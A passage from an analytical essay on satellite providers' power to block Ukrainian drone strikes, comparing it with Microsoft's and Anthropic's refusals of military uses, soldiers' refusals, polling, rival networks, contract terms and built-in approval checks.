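### What happened when Microsoft and Anthropic refused

Two other suppliers have recently refused military uses, and their cases show how much depends on the customer.

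In August 2025, the Guardian reported allegations that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms forbid such use. In late September, its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. He wrote that Microsoft, as a company, decides what to offer its customers.

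By then Unit 8200 had apparently moved its data. According to a Guardian extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it did so within days of the first article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The refusal made some extra work for the unit but probably did not end the surveillance. Ukraine's drone crews could not have moved to another satellite network so quickly.

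In February 2026, Hegseth demanded that Anthropic drop its contractual bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance and accept all lawful uses of its AI model, Claude. The company refused this demand from its own government, and in March the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed within 180 days (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)).

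The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed less about weapons than about who should decide. Fortune (2026) quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the military did not want to use AI for weapons "that operate without human involvement". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon could choose contractors who shared its vision, and refused only to remove the restrictions.

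Courts have since split. In August, federal judge Rita Lin set aside one designation, finding that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for its criticism (Fortune (2026)). In September, an appeals court in Washington voted 2 to 1 to uphold another designation under a different law, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority held that a supplier that can disable a product by altering it can be a security risk even if it acts "with noble intentions". The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

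In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court probably would.

The majority's reasoning seems to apply at least as well to a satellite company, since SpaceX can disconnect a terminal in flight, whereas Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". Nobody has reported any move to designate SpaceX. But if the ruling stands, an American supplier risks more by refusing its own government, which could end its military business, than by refusing a foreign army, which would mostly risk complaints.

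Anthropic's restrictions also differed from a speed cap because the company had written them into its contracts and they limited what its technology could be used for. Its ban on lethal autonomous warfare was meant to keep people in control of weapons, whereas SpaceX cuts off the person controlling the weapon when it refuses a connection.

### Compared with refusal by soldiers and officers

Soldiers can already refuse some orders. They must disobey a clearly unlawful order, such as one to shoot prisoners, but can go to prison for disobeying a lawful one. The table compares this with the provider's power to block strikes.

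| | Soldiers and officers | The provider |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | Everyone in the chain of command | The network's owner, and in part the home government |
| How many must agree | Everyone who could carry out the order | One person may be enough |
| What they know | Often the target, the live picture and the orders | Account, location and speed |
| Whether they must give reasons | Usually, to a commander or a court | No |
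| How an army can bypass it | Find someone willing, or automate the task | Find another link, or automate the task |

The reliability of a veto depends partly on how many people must refuse before a strike is blocked. If a drone pilot refuses, the commander can give the controls to someone else. Suppose each of three pilots has a one-in-five chance of refusing an ordinary strike out of a personal doubt. The chance that all three refuse is 1 in 125, so one person's error rarely stops a mission. But if the order is to attack a hospital, all three may refuse for the same reason. Refusal by soldiers therefore tends to stop bad orders while letting sound ones through. At a satellite provider, one person's mistaken doubt is enough to block a sound order.

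This argument somewhat overstates soldiers' willingness to refuse wrongful orders. Many have carried out atrocious orders out of fear, loyalty or hatred of the enemy, and a distant company may be free of those pressures. Soldiers also risk prison for refusing, while Musk has faced few consequences. That threat discourages frivolous refusals, but it must discourage many justified ones too.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* explains why it matters, beyond any single strike, that more than one party can block an attack. Even dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, which distributes power through society, but weapons that fully replace soldiers could obey one person or a small group. A remotely steered drone still needs a pilot, who might refuse, while a drone that finishes its mission on its own needs no pilot and, after launch, no satellite link provider.

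A provider veto is a poor replacement for the thousands of separate decisions that Forethought fears losing. It would keep somebody outside the army who could say no, but it would reduce those decisions to one. If the network's owner and the head of government were allies, the two could allow or forbid drone operations without anyone else's agreement.

### Public opinion

No pollster appears to have asked directly whether a satellite company should be able to block a strike. The closest is a YouGov survey of 1,500 American adults in September 2023, just after the Crimea story broke. In that survey, 19 per cent thought Musk and his companies had helped Ukraine's war effort, 23 per cent thought they had hurt it and 46 per cent were unsure. Thirty-seven per cent supported the US military's partnership with SpaceX on Starlink for Ukraine, and 24 per cent opposed it.

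Polls about AI companies show more support for a supplier's right to refuse. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults for ITIF, a technology think tank, on 25 February 2026, during the Anthropic dispute. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (ITIF, 2026) reports that 53 per cent would let AI companies restrict how others use their technology, while 29 per cent would require them to give the military full access. The question mentioned bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, so some respondents may have supported those bans more than the companies' power to impose them. They might have answered very differently if asked about slowing an ally's air defences.

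In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*, 42 per cent of voters said the company should decide, 23 per cent wanted it to work out a compromise with the military, and 17 per cent said the military should be able to use any important American technology. In a Data for Progress poll released by the campaign group Demand Progress, 53 per cent thought the government should not be able to compel unrestricted military access to AI.

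Surveys suggest that public trust in technology companies is limited. In the Morning Consult survey, only 14 per cent named AI companies as the institution they trusted most on AI decisions, the same share as the military, while 22 per cent named an independent scientific or ethics board, the most common choice. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* found that voters now consider big technology companies a greater threat to the country than big government. Among Morning Consult's respondents, 79 per cent wanted a person to make the final decision whenever an army uses lethal force, with equal support among Democrats and Republicans.

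## Other networks and binding contracts as ways to spread the power

An army that worries about refusals can buy a connection from a second network or sign a contract that limits when its provider may refuse. Ukraine had done little of either when the speed limits began in October 2026. Reuters looked for a European substitute the next day and found nothing ready that soldiers could attach to their drones. Its report, carried by The Straits Times as *Can Europe step in as Ukraine struggles with Starlink* (2026), quotes Bohdan Sas of the Ukrainian drone company Buntar Aerospace as saying that nobody should rely on one system "that can be switched off".

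### OneWeb, the rival already in Ukraine

The French company Eutelsat runs OneWeb, a low-orbit network that has served Ukraine since 2024. OneWeb has more than 600 satellites, while Starlink has more than 11,000, according to *Ukraine's Starlink woes spur Europe to look for non-Musk alternatives* (Novelly and Demarest, 2026). OneWeb needs fewer satellites to cover the globe because they orbit at about 1,200 km, where each one covers more ground. Compared with an orbit at 550 km, the extra height adds only about 9 milliseconds to a round trip, but it makes a terminal's signal nearly five times weaker when it reaches the satellite, which is one reason OneWeb's terminals are bigger than Starlink's.

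Terminal size is the main obstacle to using other networks on drones. The most compact OneWeb terminals weigh more than 10 kg and cost over $7,000, while a Starlink Mini weighs about 1 kg and costs $300 to $500 (Pultarova and Cheshire, *The Race to Replace Starlink on the Battlefield*, 2026). A OneWeb terminal that the American manufacturer Kymeta makes for uncrewed vehicles and boats weighs just under 11 kg (Electronics360, *Compact satellite terminal engineered for mobility operations*, 2026), while a whole Hornet drone weighs about 15 kg. Power is less of a problem, since the Kymeta terminal averages under 100 watts. On a 45-minute flight it would use about 75 watt-hours, which a battery weighing less than half a kilogram can supply.

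Eutelsat's chief executive, Jean-François Fallacher, said on French television in October that drones can use the service. Christian Freiherr von der Ropp, an independent satellite consultant, told Reuters that the terminals' cost, weight, bulk and power consumption limit their use at the front. Both can be right, because the burden depends on the vehicle. A OneWeb terminal would add little to a Sea Baby naval drone, which is large and already has much costlier communications. A large ground robot could also carry one, as could a big drone that relays the link to smaller ones, but the Hornets that hunt trucks could not.

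OneWeb also lacks the capacity to replace Starlink along the whole front. Pultarova and Cheshire report that demand there already reduces Starlink's speed from a peak of 200 megabits per second to about 10 per terminal, and a drone's video needs perhaps 5. OneWeb, with about one eighteenth as many satellites, could probably carry only the most important missions.

Few Ukrainian units have switched from Starlink to Eutelsat. In early 2025, Eutelsat's then chief executive, Eva Berneke, said the company would need "a couple of months" to supply 40,000 terminals (Kyiv Independent). That April, Ukraine had fewer than a thousand terminals connected to Eutelsat and roughly 50,000 connected to Starlink (Reuters' *Germany funds Eutelsat internet in Ukraine as Musk tensions rise*). By March 2026, the Ukrainian satellite expert Volodymyr Stepanets put the number of Starlink terminals in military hands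 at 100,000. At $7,000 each, replacing them all would cost $700 million before monthly fees. Replacing only the 2,000 terminals in command posts would cost $14 million and protect those units from a Starlink outage like the one in July 2025. A newer military terminal that fits in a rucksack, described by The Maritime Executive, would suit command posts.

### Networks that are not ready

Amazon's Leo network may eventually suit small drones better. The smallest terminal Amazon has announced is about 18 cm square, and in 2023 the company expected to make its standard model for less than $400. Leo passed 400 satellites on 24 November 2026 (Jewett, 2026, *Arianespace Mission Takes Amazon Leo to More than 400 Satellites*), and Amazon has booked 120 rockets to launch more than 5,000 more, starting in 2029 (Amazon, 2026). In July, Amazon's chief executive expected the first commercial service before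 the end of the year (Chen, 2026, *Amazon Leo nears 400 satellites, initial service to begin this year*). Amazon does not appear to have offered service to Ukrainian forces, and it would have to let them use it on weapons.

The European Union plans a network of about 300 satellites called IRIS². The EU's security research institute expected it to operate from 2030 (EUISS, 2025). Pultarova and Cheshire report that launches will not begin before 2030, in which case full service would come later. Either way, Ukraine cannot count on IRIS² for this war.

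Ukraine has begun its own network, UASAT LEO, with a planned 245 low-orbit satellites for controlling drones without Starlink (Via Satellite, *Is Europe Moving Fast Enough to Close its Space Defense Gaps?*). Stepanets expected the first satellite in October 2026. A Ukrainian test satellite named Obria Nano was working in orbit by the end of that month and may be the one he meant (Singsit, 2026, *Ukraine's first sovereign communications satellite now operating in orbit*). A single satellite in low orbit passes over Ukraine for only a few minutes at a time, so it can be used to test equipment but cannot be used to control a drone for a whole flight. Ukraine has also tested a geostationary satellite terminal at the front. It could connect headquarters, but the signal delay makes it poorly suited to strike drones.

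Other plans are at an earlier stage. In October the Finnish companies ICEYE and Nokia agreed to develop satellite communications with Ukraine's defence ministry and expected their first satellites in 2028. The agreement is a letter of intent (Jewett, 2026, *Iceye and Nokia Look to Develop Satcom Capability for Ukraine*), so it does not yet oblige anyone to build them. Canada has signed a CA$2.3 billion contract for the Telesat Lightspeed network, which *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) discusses as a later option for Ukraine. Germany planned to put a €6.7 billion military space package before its parliament in December, according to SatNews' *Eutelsat Prepares First 32-Satellite Launch for OneWeb Renewal Fleet* (2026).

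| Network | Satellites in orbit, late 2026 | Smallest terminal | Terminal price | Service in Ukraine | Government with most power over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink | More than 11,000 | About 1 kg, fits a small drone | $300–500 | Yes | United States |
| OneWeb | More than 600 | Over 10 kg, too heavy for a small drone | Over $7,000 | Yes, on a small scale | France, then Britain |
| Amazon Leo | More than 400 | About 18 cm square, probably fits a small drone | Under $400 to make the standard model, by Amazon's 2023 estimate | None known | United States |
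| IRIS² | None | Not known | Not known | No | The EU and its members |
| UASAT LEO | One test satellite at most | Not known | Not known | No | Ukraine |

Switching networks at short notice is hard, as Russia found when it looked for a substitute for Starlink after February 2026. Besides geostationary satellites, its forces tried a Russian system called RS-30M, which Defence24 reports was no match for Starlink either. Russia had built only 16 Rassvet satellites by then, and a Russian blogger quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *'Don't believe in fairy tales'* warned that a working network would need far more. Ukraine could do better because it can buy from Western companies, but it too would need the terminals in place before a provider refused service.

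### Who could refuse the backup

A second network reduces the danger only if the people who can block service on the first cannot also block it on the second. Amazon Leo would protect Ukraine from a decision by Musk, but much less from one by the White House, because American sanctions, export rules and emergency powers apply to Amazon as much as to SpaceX.

OneWeb is more independent. The French state is the largest shareholder in its owner, Eutelsat, and the British government has a smaller stake. But SpaceX launches OneWeb's satellites. On 7 December 2026, a SpaceX rocket launched the first 32 of 669 replacements for the ageing network (Miller, 2026, *Successful Start to OneWeb Refresh*). At 32 satellites per launch, the programme needs 21 launches. SpaceX had already flown its Falcon 9 rocket 128 times that year (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX launches 32 internet satellites to orbit*), and no European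 company comes close to that.

Launching another company's satellite gives SpaceX no control over it afterwards. SpaceX could refuse to launch more for OneWeb, but that would weaken the network slowly, as old satellites failed, and would not disconnect a drone in flight. Another launch provider has already refused OneWeb. In March 2022, Russia's space agency would not launch 36 of the company's satellites unless OneWeb guaranteed that no military would use them and the British government sold its stake. OneWeb moved its launches to SpaceX and India. Even Ukraine's test satellite went up on a SpaceX rocket, two weeks before the October speed limits (Vivdych 2026, *Two weeks before Starlink’s speed cap hit Ukraine’s drones*).

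The United States also has some influence over OneWeb's ground equipment. Washington could restrict exports of terminals made by Kymeta, an American company. An American subsidiary of Eutelsat manages the worldwide rollout of the rucksack terminal, according to *Eutelsat Network Solutions to lead global rollout of Intellian OW7MP manpack* (Oxford, 2025). Eutelsat's American business also won a two-year US military contract worth up to $64.46 million in December. That is less than 3 per cent of Eutelsat's yearly revenue, so the threat of losing it probably wouldn't determine what Eutelsat does.

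Ukraine's Eutelsat and Starshield services may share a less obvious weakness, which is their reliance on German funding. Germany was paying for the Eutelsat service in 2025 and reportedly pays for Starshield as well. A German government that wanted to restrain Ukraine could stop both payments, even though the networks belong to companies in different countries.

Governments that own satellite networks could also refuse service. Some EU governments have opposed military aid to Ukraine, and they would have a say in how the EU runs IRIS². SatNews reported in November that Britain's defence ministry had recommended the American company Lockheed Martin over Airbus for its next military satellite contract. Ukraine could rule out foreign refusals only by owning, launching and maintaining its own network, which it is many years from having.

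### What a better contract could promise

Until other networks are ready, Ukraine depends on the terms it can get from SpaceX. Its current Starshield contract reportedly ends in April 2027, so its negotiators have a few months to ask for more in the next one. The table lists six useful terms and the nearest public example of each. The secret military contracts may contain some of these terms.

| Term | What the provider would promise | Nearest public example |
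|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed area | To serve registered terminals everywhere on an agreed map, up to an agreed speed | None; under Starlink's ordinary terms, SpaceX decides the area |
| Notice | To warn the customer before any new limit | About a month in Starlink's ordinary US terms, but none for a suspension |
| Named authority | To accept orders for a limit from one office only | None |
| Written reasons | To explain each limit when it starts | None |
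| Open logs | To show the customer every change that affects its terminals | None |
| Penalties | To pay for each breach | Starlink's ordinary terms limit a customer to six months' fees |

With a guaranteed area, the Sevastopol crew would have known in 2022 where their link would end, though the map of that area would have to stay secret. The notice rule would need an exception. Ukraine wants SpaceX to disconnect a captured terminal within minutes, so the rule should apply to limits on whole groups of terminals but not to the disconnection of individual captured ones.

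Ukraine's attempt to get service over Russia shows why a named authority matters. Fedorov kept negotiating with Musk in the summer of 2026 after losing his post as defence minister, according to a Financial Times article in The Irish Times (2026). On 6 August he said it was "a difficult task right now", and he later praised Musk publicly. Musk replied that he was "trying to do the right thing" but did not mention the request. In October, the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered the slowdown, while Reuters' sources blamed the White House. A contract that named one office would make an order from anyone else a breach.

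Fallacher says that at Eutelsat, cutting off a country "is not a decision made by the CEO alone" and would go to the board. That would probably slow a hasty refusal. But he was describing the company's practice in an interview, while Eutelsat hoped to win Musk's customers, and he did not promise that the board would consult Ukraine.

Written reasons and open logs would help drone crews as well as lawyers. Before SpaceX disconnected a terminal, the network could send it a signed code showing whether the cause was the account, location, speed or a fault. The drone could then distinguish a refusal from jamming, and its crew could set a different fallback for each. It might turn back after a refusal but continue to a chosen target when jammed. The signature would stop a Russian transmitter from faking the code. An army could still program its drones to ignore the code, but it could no longer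 claim that they had no way to detect a refusal.

Penalties would have to be very large to influence SpaceX. Poland's foreign minister said in 2025 that his country was paying about $50 million a year for Ukraine's Starlink service. A penalty of ten times that amount would be 0.025 per cent of SpaceX's reported $2 trillion valuation. Ukraine has an estimated 250,000 to 300,000 terminals, and Starlink announced 12 million customers in the summer of 2026, so SpaceX could lose every user in Ukraine and still keep about 98 per cent of its customers. A duty to keep the service running during a dispute would help a drone crew more than compensation afterwards. American federal contracts have long included such a duty, but it protects the US government as the customer, and it is unclear whether any contract extends it to Ukraine.

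Ukraine could instead try to set the terms through regulation. Militarnyi's *Starlink on Russian Drones* argues that it should give every foreign satellite operator clear requirements and deadlines, and name the officials responsible. The article mainly concerns keeping Russian forces off these networks, but a licence to operate in Ukraine could also require operators to give notice and reasons before refusing service. This would be hard to enforce, since Ukraine's strongest sanction would be to ban a network that its own army needs.

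A contract with SpaceX alone cannot bind the president. Under the Defense Production Act, a company is not liable for damages caused by obeying an order, so Ukraine could lose its connection and receive no compensation. The American government would also have to sign the agreement. It could still break its promise, but with a named authority and open logs, Ukraine would know within hours who had broken it.

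### The arithmetic of several networks

Suppose that Ukraine could use *k* networks and that each would refuse a given strike with probability *p*, independently of the others. If any one connection is enough, the strike is blocked only when all of them refuse:

P(blocked) = pᵏ.

If the rules instead require every network to consent, a single refusal is enough:

P(blocked) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With an invented refusal rate of p = 0.2, the results are:

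| Number of networks | Any one is enough | All must consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.488 |

Out of 1,000 planned strikes, one network would block 200. Three networks that serve as backups for one another would block 8, and three that must all agree would block 488. Adding networks can therefore make blocked strikes much rarer or much more common, depending on whether one network's approval is enough or all must approve.

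The figure of 8 is too optimistic if the networks answer to the same government. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the government orders all three to refuse. When it gives no order, each refuses by itself one time in nine, which keeps each network's total refusal rate at 0.2. The chance that all three refuse is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101,

so they block about 101 strikes in 1,000. Adding a fourth or a tenth American network would never bring the number below 100, because the government's order stops them all. A European network helps more than another American one for this reason, even if it is slower and costs more.

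The formula also assumes that a drone can change networks. A Hornet with one small terminal cannot do this in flight. If SpaceX disconnects it, OneWeb can help only with a later mission, after the crew has found a drone big enough to carry a OneWeb terminal. A naval drone carrying several systems can switch immediately, so it gets much more protection from the same set of networks.

### Building the check in deliberately

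Backup links protect an army from mistaken, political or self-interested refusals, but they also let it get around well-founded ones. If Musk was right to fear the raid on Sevastopol, a second network with coverage there would have let it go ahead.

Governments that want an outside check on Ukraine's drones therefore have to impose it by some means other than the satellite connection, as some have done with missiles. The United States supplied Ukraine with long-range ATACMS missiles on the condition, lifted in November 2024, that it not fire them into Russia. Many Ukrainians thought the rule was wrong, but they knew about it before they planned a strike, knew who had made it, and could argue with that government until it changed the rule.

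Engineers could also build the check into the weapon. A drone's software might arm the warhead only after receiving signed approval from both its crew and reviewers outside the unit. The approval would expire after ten minutes unless they renewed it. These messages could travel over any network, so switching providers would not avoid the review. Similarly, some American nuclear weapons stay locked until someone enters a code from higher command.

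Suppose three reviewers see the drone's video and any two can stop a strike. If each independently refuses 90 per cent of reckless strikes and 20 per cent of ordinary ones, together they stop about 97 per cent of the reckless strikes and 10 per cent of the ordinary ones.

Such a review would prevent some lawful Ukrainian strikes, including any in which jamming blocked the approval. It would also take time. A crew waiting for a convoy may have enough time for a review, but an interceptor pilot does not. Interceptors could be exempt, since their targets are other drones.
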